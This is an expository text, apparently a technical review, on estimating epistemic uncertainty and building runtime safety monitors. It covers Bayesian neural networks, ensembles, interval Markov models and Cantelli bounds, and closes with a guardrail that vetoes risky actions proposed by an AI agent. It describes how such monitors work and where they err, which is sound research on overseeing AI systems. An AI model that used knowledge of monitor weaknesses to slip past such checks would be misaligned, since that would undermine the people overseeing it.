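A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights $w$ with a posterior distribution over all possible weights:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto p(w)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

To make a prediction, it averages the outputs of many networks drawn from this distribution. The epistemic uncertainty is how much their outputs differ for a given input. Researchers hope that networks which all fit the data will agree near it and disagree elsewhere. No one can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it.

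The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the usual way. It measures how sharply the posterior falls off as the weights move away from their trained values, and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature. Weights that the data pin down get a small variance, while weights that hardly affect the fit get a large one. The next step treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. If $g(x)$ lists how much the output changes with each weight and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the output has variance $v(x) = g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\, g(x)$. For a classifier with two classes and a mean score difference $m(x)$, the averaged probability is approximately

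$$\Pr(y=1\mid x) \approx \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right)$$

A large variance pulls the probability towards one half. Engineers can apply the method to a trained network without retraining it and restrict it to the last layer to save time.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that with this approximation, confidence far from the data levels off below 100 percent, even if only the last layer is Bayesian. The experiments used pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart and noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. Ordinary networks were at least 98.8 percent confident on the noise. The last-layer version reduced this to between 51 and 68 percent, where the ideal is 50. It also lowered confidence on familiar pictures, from an average of 96 percent to 76 percent for two CIFAR-10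 classes.

These results call for caution for two reasons. The team set the width of the prior partly by rewarding low confidence on noise, so more noise was a fairly easy test. Also, when the test used all ten MNIST digits instead of two, the last-layer version was still 99.9 percent confident on distant noise, where an ideal classifier would be 10 percent confident. A version covering every layer lowered this to 56 percent.

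*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) explains the remaining overconfidence. Far from the data, the mean score grows in proportion to the distance, and the variance grows with its square. The interval around the score therefore widens only as fast as the score grows, and their ratio settles at a constant. Suppose the mean score $m$ and the variance $v$ are both 4 at some distant input. The confidence there is 92 percent, and it rises to 96 percent as the input moves further away. The proposed repair adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. Confidence then falls to an even split between the classes, without changing the mean prediction anywhere.

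### Gaps between clusters

A rarely visited state can lie between states the robot has visited often. For example, the robot may have driven thousands of times at low and high speeds but almost never at medium speed. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* by Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) is the key comparison for this case. It examines two popular approximations to Bayesian inference in neural networks. Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent normal distribution and fits these distributions to the posterior as closely as possible. Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units during prediction and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty.

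For networks with one hidden layer, Foong and colleagues proved that neither dropout nor the mean-field method can represent much extra uncertainty in certain gaps. With dropout, the variance at a point between two inputs is never greater than the larger of the variances at those inputs. With the mean-field method, the variance on certain lines between data points is never greater than the sum of the variances at those points. If the standard deviation is 1 cm in both clusters, it can be at most 1 cm in the gap with dropout and 1.4 cm with the mean-field method, however wide the gap is. Because the weights are independent, each hidden unit adds its own variance to the total, and the contributions can't cancel near the data and reappear between the clusters, as they could if the weights were correlated.

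Their experiment on two clusters of points compared both methods with references for the exact posterior that need much more computation. The references gave clearly more uncertainty in the gap than in the clusters. The two approximations gave the same uncertainty in both places, and their standard deviations in the gap were often too small by a factor of ten. The paper also proves that deeper networks can in principle represent the missing uncertainty, but training did not produce it. Even when the researchers started a deeper network from a solution with the right shape, further training removed that shape.

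Because of these errors, using uncertainty to decide where to collect data can work worse than choosing at random. In another test, on 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion system, each method started with five records and added 50 more, each time taking the one whose prediction was most uncertain. A Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide network reached a prediction error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when records were chosen at random. The one-hidden-layer mean-field network reached 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choice. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The network had never sampled the clusters nearest the middle of the data.

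Defenders of Bayesian neural networks can fairly blame the approximation, since the exact posterior behaved well. The linearised Laplace approximation, which is decades older than the mean-field methods in current use, is a remedy that needs less computation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that it gives far better uncertainty estimates between clusters, although it is harder to apply to large networks.

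### What exact inference does not guarantee

D'Angelo and Henning argue that even the exact posterior need not become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In their simplest example, only two functions are possible, and they differ everywhere. Enough data from one small region shows which is correct, which removes the uncertainty at every input, including unobserved ones. To avoid the usual approximations, they studied infinitely wide networks, where exact inference is possible, and checked small networks with a computationally demanding sampling method. With ReLU units, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the data. On pairs of handwritten digits, the most uncertain familiar image had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain unfamiliar one, a picture of clothing. These extremes show that the two groups overlap in uncertainty, but not by how much.

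The two papers are compatible. Foong and colleagues found that exact inference widens the interval in a particular kind of gap, while D'Angelo and Henning deny that it must do so everywhere. In both, the result depends on the prior over functions, which the network's architecture and weight prior determine. D'Angelo and Henning show, for example, that networks with cosine units approximate the squared-exponential kernel and become uncertain away from the data, at least in problems with few input dimensions.

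Low uncertainty far from the data is sometimes justified. When the true function was periodic, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel kept its uncertainty low well outside the data and had about half the test error of one with a squared-exponential kernel (0.014 against 0.029). If a robot's wheel produces the same vibration on every turn, an engineer would want the model to use that fact. But the model's uncertainty then no longer indicates where data are missing, and if the assumption of periodicity is wrong, this can't be detected from the intervals.

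### Ensembles and larger models

A deep ensemble avoids explicit distributions over weights. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and average their predictions. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}H(p_j)$$

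Entropy, $H$, measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is one bit when two outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Suppose one network gives a 90 percent probability of a collision and another gives 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, and $I$ is about 0.53 bits. If both networks give 50 percent, the average is the same but $I$ is zero, because the two predictions are identical.

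*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports that earlier comparisons found that ensembles beat more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks, including the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and that uncertainty estimates generally improve as models grow. But the estimates can get worse if each member of an ensemble is itself an average of many networks, because the members become more alike. Averaging 64 independent networks divides the standard deviation of their outputs by eight, so such averages disagree far less than the individual networks do. Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in this way. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less on pictures of house numbers and gradually became worse at recognising them as unfamiliar.

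Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like such an average internally. In small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement between ensemble members did fall as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed the same and their ability to separate digits from pictures of clothing improved slightly. The wider networks therefore still ranked inputs by uncertainty just as well, although the uncertainty values were smaller. If engineers tune a monitor's fixed threshold on a small network and then switch to a larger one, the monitor could stop raising alarms.

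Kirsch defends ensembles by arguing that the disagreement is hidden rather than lost. Splitting a large network into varied sub-networks recovered some of it, including in modern image models. Kirsch grants that the shrinkage could have other explanations. The hypothesis would also apply to foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, but these experiments tested only image classifiers and smaller networks.

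### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Most of these studies judge uncertainty by whether it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) question that standard in a newer benchmark, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They point out that the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common each input is in the two groups, not on whether the model's predictions are wrong. A network may do well on an unfamiliar picture and badly on a familiar one.

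They instead measured regret, which is how much worse a model's prediction is than the best possible one. This requires knowing the best possible prediction, so they used images that many people had labelled. If 60 percent of people call a blurry animal a cat and 40 percent call it a dog, the best prediction is 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog. A model that predicts 90 percent cat and 10 percent dog has some regret even if the animal is a cat. Across fourteen methods, the ranking by regret was largely unlike the rankings for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing new training data. Some methods near the top of one ranking were near the bottom of another. The rankings changed little when the researchers repeated the training, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

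The regret test is more relevant to a monitor that needs to know how far off its risk estimate could be, while a monitor that treats every unfamiliar input as unsafe needs a good detector of such inputs. A method that did well on one test may be a poor choice for the other purpose. The regret test also uses images that resemble the training data, so it provides little evidence about truly rare situations.

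Researchers also disagree about whether these methods measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In a 2024 comparison of nineteen methods, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty ranked inputs in a similar order, with a correlation of at least 0.78. They concluded that the two estimates were capturing the same thing. Paplhám and colleagues answer that the true quantities may also be correlated, for instance if a model makes most of its errors on ambiguous images.

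Jiménez and colleagues (2026), also discussed in the benchmark, trained models repeatedly on fresh datasets from a synthetic process whose true probabilities they knew. The uncertainty methods captured only part of the variation between the trained models and none of the bias, meaning the error the models had in common. Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal this bias, because networks that all underestimate a risk by the same amount give the same estimate.

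## From transition intervals to a worst-case risk

A monitor compares a single risk figure with its alarm threshold, but a learned interval Markov model may contain thousands of intervals. The monitor also usually can't observe the system's current state, so it has to allow for uncertainty about the state and the transition probabilities at the same time. When the probabilities are known, a standard method handles the hidden state.

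### Filtering with known probabilities

A hidden Markov model is a Markov model whose states an observer sees only through imperfect readings. It has a probability $P(s,s')$ for each transition and a probability $O(z \mid s)$ for each reading $z$ in each state. Filtering maintains a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state the system might be in. When a new reading arrives, the monitor uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state. It then multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of the actual reading in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

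$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,s')}{\sum_{u} O(z \mid u)\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,u)}$$

Junges and colleagues work through an update for the landing aircraft. The vehicle starts to the right of the runway, and at the next step it is equally likely to have stayed there or moved to the middle. The perception module reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. After a report of "middle", the belief that the vehicle is there is 9/13, or about 69 percent. By the next report, the aircraft is close and the module makes few errors, so if that report places the vehicle on the left, the belief that it has crossed rises above 99 percent.

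The monitor then averages the states' risks, weighted by the belief. Each update goes through the model's transitions once, so filtering is fast even for fairly large models.

### The highest risk over all permitted models

If the transition probabilities are intervals, the model stands for every hidden Markov model whose probabilities lie inside them. Skurka and colleagues define their interval monitor as the highest risk that any of these models gives for the readings so far:

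$$M(\tau) = \max_{H} R_H(\tau)$$

If the true model is one of those permitted, the maximum risk cannot be lower than the risk under the true model, which is the ideal monitor's output, so the interval monitor is cautious for every sequence of readings. But this requires all the intervals to contain the true values, and the monitor's linearly updating intervals do not guarantee that.

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera gives the same reading on a dry floor (state A) and an oily one (state B). Oil is rare, and the robot has little experience of it, so the model puts the probability of oil between 0.01 and 0.2. The risk is 0.05 on a dry floor and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8 on an oily one. If $b$ is the probability of oil and $r$ is the risk on an oily floor, the total risk is

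$$R = 0.05(1-b) + b\,r$$

The lowest value, about 0.05, comes from $b = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. The highest, 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, comes from $b = 0.2$ and $r = 0.8$. With a threshold of 0.1, the interval monitor raises an alarm even though a dry floor is at least four times as likely as an oily one.

A reading that favours oil increases the maximum further. Suppose the camera reports a dark patch on 80 percent of oily floors and 40 percent of dry ones. After such a report, the highest permitted probability of oil is no longer 0.2 but

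$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and the maximum risk is 0.30. The minimum hardly moves, so the reading has widened the risk interval. If the camera reports no patch, the maximum falls to 0.108, and a second clear image with independent errors lowers it to 0.07, which ends the alarm. The robot still knows no more about how often floors are oily or how dangerous they are. A good sensor can therefore stop an unnecessary alarm without any narrowing of the learned intervals.

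### Why the parts cannot be maximised separately

The risk of a violation after a reading is a conditional probability, equal to the probability of the reading and a violation together divided by the probability of the reading. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, by Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), points out that maximizing these two probabilities separately and then dividing gives the wrong answer, because the two maxima may come from different models.

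Maximizing the numerator and denominator separately can underestimate the worst-case risk. After one clear image, the highest numerator is 0.056, when oil has probability 0.2. The highest denominator is 0.596, when oil has probability 0.01, because clear images are more common on dry floors. The ratio of these two values is 0.094, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so this shortcut would suppress the alarm even though the correct maximum is 0.108.

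Dividing the highest numerator by the lowest denominator gives a bound that is always cautious but can be much too high. For the dark patch, it gives 0.36 instead of 0.30, or 0.45 if the calculation also ignores that the probabilities of a dry and an oily floor must add up to one. This is called the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, which treats several appearances of one unknown quantity as if they were separate unknowns. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives an example in which two outcomes, worth +10 and −10, are always equally likely, so the expected value is exactly 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −5 to 5.

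The interval monitor avoids these errors because it compares whole models, in which the transition probabilities out of each state add up to one.

### Computing the maximum

There are infinitely many permitted models, so the monitor can't run a filter on each. It could instead track the set of all beliefs the models might produce. Junges and colleagues studied this approach for Markov decision processes, in which some steps depend on a choice, such as a driver's decision to wait or go, and the model gives no probabilities for the choices. The monitor needs to store only the corners of the set, because the highest risk always occurs at a corner. But Junges and colleagues constructed models with $2n+1$ states whose belief sets have $2^n$ corners, so a model with 61 states could require the monitor to store more than a billion corners.

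Discarding some of the corners is unsafe, because a later reading can turn a belief that looks harmless into the one with the highest risk. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also fail badly. In one of their examples, a monitor drops a state with probability 1/4, and the next reading is possible only if the system was in that state and has just left it. The monitor would then assign zero probability to a reading that had just occurred.

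Skurka and colleagues avoid tracking beliefs by adapting a method that Junges and colleagues developed for decision processes. It waits until the readings are known and then asks which permitted probabilities make a violation most likely, given those readings:

1. Calculate the highest risk of each state within the horizon. This works backwards from the last step, each time giving the most dangerous next states as much probability as the intervals allow.
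2. Make one copy of the model for each reading received so far, so that a path through the copies is one possible history of the system. From each state in the last copy, add a transition to an end state called "violation", with that state's risk as its probability, and one to an end state called "safe" with the remaining probability.
3. Turn the intervals into actions. Each action is an extreme combination of the probabilities they permit, and mixtures of actions cover everything in between. The result is a Markov decision process, in which choosing a policy means choosing the unknown probabilities.
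4. Send every path that disagrees with a reading back to the start.
5. Find the policy with the highest probability of eventually reaching "violation".

The fourth step handles the division. In the dark patch example, the available actions set the probability of oil to 0.01 or 0.2. With 0.2, an attempt ends in "violation" with probability 0.144 and in "safe" with probability 0.336. In the other 52 percent of cases, the camera would have reported no patch, so the path returns to the start for another attempt. The probability of eventually reaching "violation" is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.336), or 0.30. Setting the probability of oil to 0.01 gives only about 0.06, so an imagined opponent who wants a violation would choose 0.2.

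Standard software for Markov decision processes can solve the last step, and Skurka and colleagues show that the whole calculation takes polynomial time. But the unrolled model grows with every reading, so a monitor needs more memory the longer it runs.

Which approach is faster depends on the system. In tests by Junges and colleagues, tracking beliefs took about 0.01 seconds per reading on one landing model and completed all 50 test sequences. When they gave the sensor two internal states, tracking beliefs did not reach 100 readings in any of the 50 sequences within the limit of one second per reading. The unrolling method completed all 50, taking an average of 0.09 seconds for the hundredth reading.

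Sending paths back to the start creates loops, which can make the calculation slow and numerically unreliable. Across 318 test problems, Češka and colleagues found that the looping method gave wrong answers on 171 when it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They had chosen problems that were hard to solve, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. Their replacement needs no loops. To check whether the highest conditional risk exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, it looks for a policy that makes

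$$\Pr(\text{violation and readings}) - \lambda\,\Pr(\text{readings})$$

positive. For the dark patch with $\lambda = 0.25$, the best value is 0.144 − 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.024, so the monitor raises an alarm. With $\lambda = 0.35$ it is −0.024, and there is no alarm. A monitor that needs the risk itself can repeat the test, halving the range of possible values each time, and reach a precision of one in a million in at most 20 rounds. On a large landing model, the new method processed 250 readings in an average of 0.42 seconds, compared with 21.7 seconds for the earlier monitoring software.

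### How worst cases accumulate

The interval monitor assumes that every unknown probability takes its most dangerous permitted value at once. Over several steps, this can produce a much higher risk than any single interval suggests. Suppose the robot's route passes through three rarely visited areas, each with the loading bay's record of one failure in ten visits. The upper end of the credible interval for each is 0.41, so the highest risk for the route is

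$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.80$$

With the observed failure rate of 0.1 in each area, the risk would be 0.27. With the linearly updating interval for the bay, whose upper end is 0.55, the maximum risk would be 0.91.

If the three risks are unrelated, 0.80 is far more cautious than you would expect from 95 percent intervals. Each true risk has a 2.5 percent posterior probability of being above the upper end of its interval, so the chance that all three are is about one in 64,000. The combined risk could also exceed 0.80 in other ways, for example if one area is much worse than 0.41, but the total posterior probability that it exceeds 0.80 is still below one in a thousand. A 95 percent credible interval for the combined risk runs from about 0.19 to 0.67.

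Long horizons have the same effect on well-visited states. After 1,000 visits without a failure, the risk in a state is below 0.003 with 95 percent probability. If a system passes through 35 such states, one for each step in the larger landing model's horizon, combining the separate bounds gives a risk of just under 10 percent. The 95 percent bound on the combined risk is only 4.4 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the first calculation would trigger an alarm even though the system has never failed in any of these states, and the second would not.

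*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, by Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), addresses this problem in planning by limiting how many states may depart from their best estimates. If each of 100 states has an independent 5 percent chance of departing from its estimate, then by their formula no more than 11 will do so, with 95 percent probability. A planner can then guard against 11 departures instead of 100. If only one of the robot's three areas could have a risk as high as 0.41 and the other two each had a risk of 0.1, the highest risk for the route would be 0.52. The limit makes sense only if most of the estimates are roughly right, which is doubtful when each is based on ten visits.

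### What the states have in common

Risks are often related, because several states may depend on the same cause. For example, oil could make the floor slippery in all three areas. A shared cause makes it more plausible that all three risks are at their worst together, but it also means that data from one area are informative about the others. At the extreme, if all three areas have exactly the same risk, the robot effectively has three failures in 30 visits. The upper end of the credible interval for each area then falls from 0.41 to 0.26, and the highest risk for the route is 0.59.

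| Assumption about the three areas | Risk for the route |
|---|---|
| Each at its observed failure rate, 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Each at its posterior mean, 0.17 | 0.42 |
| One at 0.41, the others at 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Same risk in all three, upper end from pooled data | 0.59 |
| Unrelated risks, upper end for the whole route | 0.67 |
| Each at its own upper end, 0.41 | 0.80 |

An interval model that learns each state separately cannot use such connections. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that choosing the worst values independently is especially conservative when the transition probabilities depend on common underlying factors, as they do in many applications. A common factor may also raise one risk while lowering another. Heavy traffic in a warehouse could make collisions more likely in the corridor but less likely in the bay, because robots spend less time there. The worst cases for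 the corridor and the bay could then never happen together, but the monitor would still combine them.

The unrolled model can also make the risk estimate too cautious because it has a separate copy of each state for every step, which lets the calculation give the same transition different probabilities at different times. Suppose a driver ignores a stop signal with a fixed but unknown probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and a collision happens only if the driver obeys the first signal and ignores the second. The risk is $(1-p)p$, which is at most 0.25. But the calculation can use 0.1 for the first signal and 0.9 for the second, which gives a risk of 0.81.

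Researchers accept this because independence makes the worst case much easier to compute. If each state's unknowns are independent of the others, the calculation can work backwards one step at a time and choose the worst values for each state separately. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls this assumption rectangularity and examines how far it can be weakened before step-by-step calculation stops working. Without it, the best choice in one state may depend on choices in all the others. Mannor and colleagues proved that finding the best plan under their limit is NP-hard if the departures are fixed in advance, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if the departures can depend on how events unfold, because the planner then only needs to count how many remain.

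Češka and colleagues developed a method that enforces consistent choices in models with a finite number of options. In a small example, independent choices allow a conditional risk of 2/3, but requiring two related states to make the same choice limits it to 5/9. The method first computes the maximum risk under independent choices. If that is above the threshold and the choices conflict, it splits the problem into cases that rule out the conflict and tries again. It took 21 seconds to check whether a proposed monitor for a landing model could miss an alarm in any of about 180 trillion possible models. That is fast enough for checking a design, but too slow for a monitor that must respond to each reading. Since independent choices can only raise the maximum, a monitor that allows them is faster and still conservative, but it raises extra alarms.

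### Interval and frequency monitors compared

Skurka and colleagues tested whether the interval monitor's conservatism is useful by comparing it with the frequency monitor, which uses raw frequencies instead of intervals. The test systems were landing aircraft, pairs of robots that must not collide, and a game of snakes and ladders in which the "risk" is the probability of reaching the final square. They had 101 to 21,520 states. The researchers gave both monitors the same number of samples, tested them on 500 sequences of readings (200 for the largest systems), and repeated the procedure ten times.

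On a system of two robots with 1,001 states, the frequency monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did. At many thresholds, the frequency monitor therefore missed more unsafe cases than the ideal monitor, which the interval monitor never did on this system. The published version of the paper, by Skurka and colleagues, also gives the error rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

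| Monitor | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 76.1% | 17.0% |
| Interval | 70.6% | 21.4% |
| Frequency | 76.1% | 17.1% |

The false negative rates are high because the average includes thresholds near 1, where hardly any sequence triggers an alarm. The interval monitor's false negative rate was 5.5 percentage points lower than the frequency monitor's, and its false positive rate was 4.3 points higher. On average, the frequency monitor performed almost exactly as well as the ideal one because it overestimated risks about as often as it underestimated them, mostly by small amounts, and the errors cancelled out.

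The researchers compared the monitors at equal thresholds, so these figures do not show that the interval monitor is better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. Lowering the threshold of any monitor makes it miss fewer dangers and raise more false alarms. For a system like this one, where the frequency monitor's errors are small, slightly lowering that monitor's threshold might achieve much the same result without intervals.

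Lowering the threshold helps much less when the frequency monitor rates a dangerous situation as almost safe, as it sometimes did on unlikely-15. Skurka and colleagues built this system from 15 copies of a small module, each harder to reach than the last, and tested the monitors on 100 sequences they had picked because their risk was positive. A different sequence of readings leads into each module, and the learner needs several visits to a module to estimate its risk. If a module is dangerous but the few recorded visits went well, the estimated risk may be close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch it would trigger alarms almost everywhere. The interval monitor can raise the estimate in that module alone, because its intervals are wide only where visits are few.

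Caution also adds fewer false alarms where the data are good. On the small landing model, the researchers collected samples until the average gap between the highest and lowest permitted risks was below 0.001. The interval monitor then had an average false positive rate of 17.4 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for the ideal monitor, and a false negative rate of 71.3 percent, compared with 72.5 percent.

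The interval monitor is slower than the frequency monitor, taking 20 milliseconds rather than 1.8 to process a sequence of 12 readings on a two-robot system with 2,161 states. Either is fast enough for a robot that receives ten readings per second. Learning the intervals took about 220 seconds, or 110 when the researchers directed extra sampling to poorly known regions, while learning the frequencies took 9 seconds. The researchers had not tried to optimise the interval monitor's speed, and the faster algorithm from Češka and colleagues should reduce the time per reading.

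Larger systems are a more serious difficulty. On the landing model with 10,760 states, the interval monitor still avoided underestimating the risk, but every monitor's output was far from the ideal. Skurka and colleagues suspect they stopped collecting data too early and that violations were too rare in the samples. They draw no firm conclusions from this test. On the full model with 21,520 states, the experiment did not finish within its 12-hour limit.

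## Averaging, quantiles and the most cautious plausible model

The interval monitor's worst case can be a combination of transition probabilities that is very unlikely under the posterior. A monitor can avoid this by keeping the whole posterior. Every set of transition probabilities that the data have not ruled out is then a candidate model with its own risk, and the monitor must reduce the distribution of these risks to one number.

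### Four summaries of one posterior

The posterior average is the sum of each candidate model's risk weighted by its posterior probability. An upper quantile is the level that the risk stays below with a stated posterior probability, such as 95 percent. Engineers can estimate either by drawing 1,000 models from the posterior, calculating the risk in each, and taking the mean or the 950th lowest value. Because each draw is a complete model, combinations in which everything goes wrong at once tend to appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

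Sometimes only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the risk are available. Cantelli's inequality turns them into an upper bound that holds for any distribution. For a confidence level $C$,

$$\Pr\!\left(R \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{C}{1-C}}\right) \ge C$$

At 95 percent confidence the bound adds 4.36 standard deviations to the mean. For a normal distribution, 1.64 would be enough.

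The maximum over plausible models discards the candidates with very little posterior probability and reports the highest risk among the rest. The result depends on the cutoff the engineers choose, so this method needs a longer explanation, given below. The table applies the other three to the corridor, to the loading bay, which has one failure in ten visits, and to a route through three unrelated areas with the same record as the bay.

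| Summary | Corridor | Loading bay | Route through three areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 95 percent quantile | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Cantelli bound, 95 percent | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The quantile for the bay is below the 0.41 given earlier because the upper end of a 95 percent credible interval is the 97.5 percent quantile. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the quantile and the Cantelli bound raise an alarm in the bay, but the average does not. If the robot keeps failing on a tenth of its visits, the quantile drops below the threshold after about 16 visits and the Cantelli bound after 54.

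The Cantelli bound is high because it has to hold for even the worst distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. For the bay, that distribution puts 95 percent of the probability on a risk of 0.14 and 5 percent on 0.62, whereas the actual posterior gives only about a one in 2,000 chance that the risk is above 0.62. For the route, the bound even exceeds the 0.74 obtained by setting all three risks to their 95 percent quantiles at once. A method that doesn't take the worst value in every interval can therefore be more cautious than one that does.

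### A learning agent that uses Cantelli's inequality

Cantelli's inequality is useful because it saves computation. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an agent that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A second learner keeps a Dirichlet posterior for every combination of state and action. Before each move, it estimates the risk that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that after this move the agent does whatever looks safest.

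To approximate the mean risk, the second learner sets every transition probability to its posterior mean. For the variance, it works out how much the risk would change if each transition probability changed slightly, and combines these sensitivities with the posterior covariances:

$$V \approx \sum_{j} g_j^{\top}\,\Sigma_j\, g_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the state-action pairs, $g_j$ is the vector of sensitivities and $\Sigma_j$ is the covariance matrix of the Dirichlet posterior. The agent may take an action only if the resulting Cantelli bound is below a fixed risk limit. If no action qualifies, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk.

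As the agent visits a state more often, the rule relaxes because the posterior narrows and the required confidence $C$ falls. In the loading bay, lowering $C$ from 95 to 50 percent would by itself reduce the bound from 0.62 to 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.3. As $C$ approaches zero, the bound approaches the mean.

The bound is approximate because the mean and variance are. Suppose a violation happens only if the robot slips twice in the bay, and its ten visits include one slip. Squaring the posterior mean gives a risk of 0.028, but the correct posterior average is 0.038, because the two slips depend on the same unknown probability. Mitta and colleagues prove that their approximations become accurate as the number of visits grows without limit, but this doesn't show that they are accurate in a state with only ten visits.

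In their main test, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a grid of 400 squares. Each move had a 4 percent chance of slipping in a random direction. They compared a uniform prior, a weakly informative prior that favoured moves going as intended, and an accurate prior centred on the true probabilities. The table gives averages over ten agents. An episode could also end with neither a crossing nor a failure if the agent ran out of time.

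| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| None (ordinary learning with a penalty) | none | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

With the uniform prior, the stricter limit raised the agent's failure rate from 11 to 28 percent of episodes. An agent that has no information about its moves rates all of them too risky as soon as it sees an unsafe square, so it enters safety mode and picks one at random. If that move turns out well, the agent then rates it the safest and repeats it on every later visit. In one run, the agent kept choosing to stay next to the danger until it slipped.

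The weakly informative prior led to fewer failures than the accurate one at the same limit because it overestimated the chance of slipping towards a neighbouring unsafe square, putting it at 6.25 percent instead of the true 1 percent, so the agent kept its distance. When the researchers also allowed diagonal moves, the same overestimate meant that the agent crossed only about 18 times in 500 episodes. It still failed about 15 times and ran out of time in nearly all the others. Raising its limit to 0.33 produced 445 crossings and 39 failures.

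These results show how strongly the prior and the risk limit interact. The only competitor was an agent with no risk estimate, so the results don't establish that the Cantelli bound works better than a quantile or a plain average would.

### The set of plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give the most developed argument for using the maximum. They want a guardrail for AI systems, a runtime monitor that rejects a proposed action if its risk is too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' risk estimates amounts to a vote, and the member who is right may be in the minority. If 19 members put the risk at 1 percent and one puts it at 90 percent, the average is about 5 percent.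 Only the highest estimate is certain to be at least as high as the correct one.

Real theories are not equally plausible, and some absurd theory will always predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories from most to least probable under the posterior. The theory in position $n$, with posterior probability $P_n$, stays in the plausible set if

$$P_n \ge \alpha\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n)$$

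where $\alpha$ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. The monitor reports the highest risk that any theory in the set gives.

As an example, suppose the engineers consider only five possible values for the risk in the loading bay, all equally likely at first. The bay's ten visits then give this posterior:

| Risk under the theory | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 31% | 38% | 27% | 4.0% | 0.16% |

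The posterior average is 0.12 and the 95 percent quantile is 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.05, the plausible set contains the three lowest values, so its maximum is also 0.2. Lowering the cutoff to 0.009 adds 0.4 to the set, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 raises an alarm. Four more clean visits would remove 0.4 from the set and end the alarm.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

The guarantee depends on how far the posterior probability of the true theory can fall. After a reading $z$, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by $p^*(z)/\bar p(z)$, where $p^*(z)$ is the probability the true theory gave to the reading, and $\bar p(z)$ is the posterior average over all theories. The same reading multiplies the inverse of the posterior probability, $W$, by $\bar p(z)/p^*(z)$. Readings actually occur with probability $p^*(z)$, so on average the factor is

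$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{\bar p(z)}{p^*(z)} = \sum_z \bar p(z) \le 1$$

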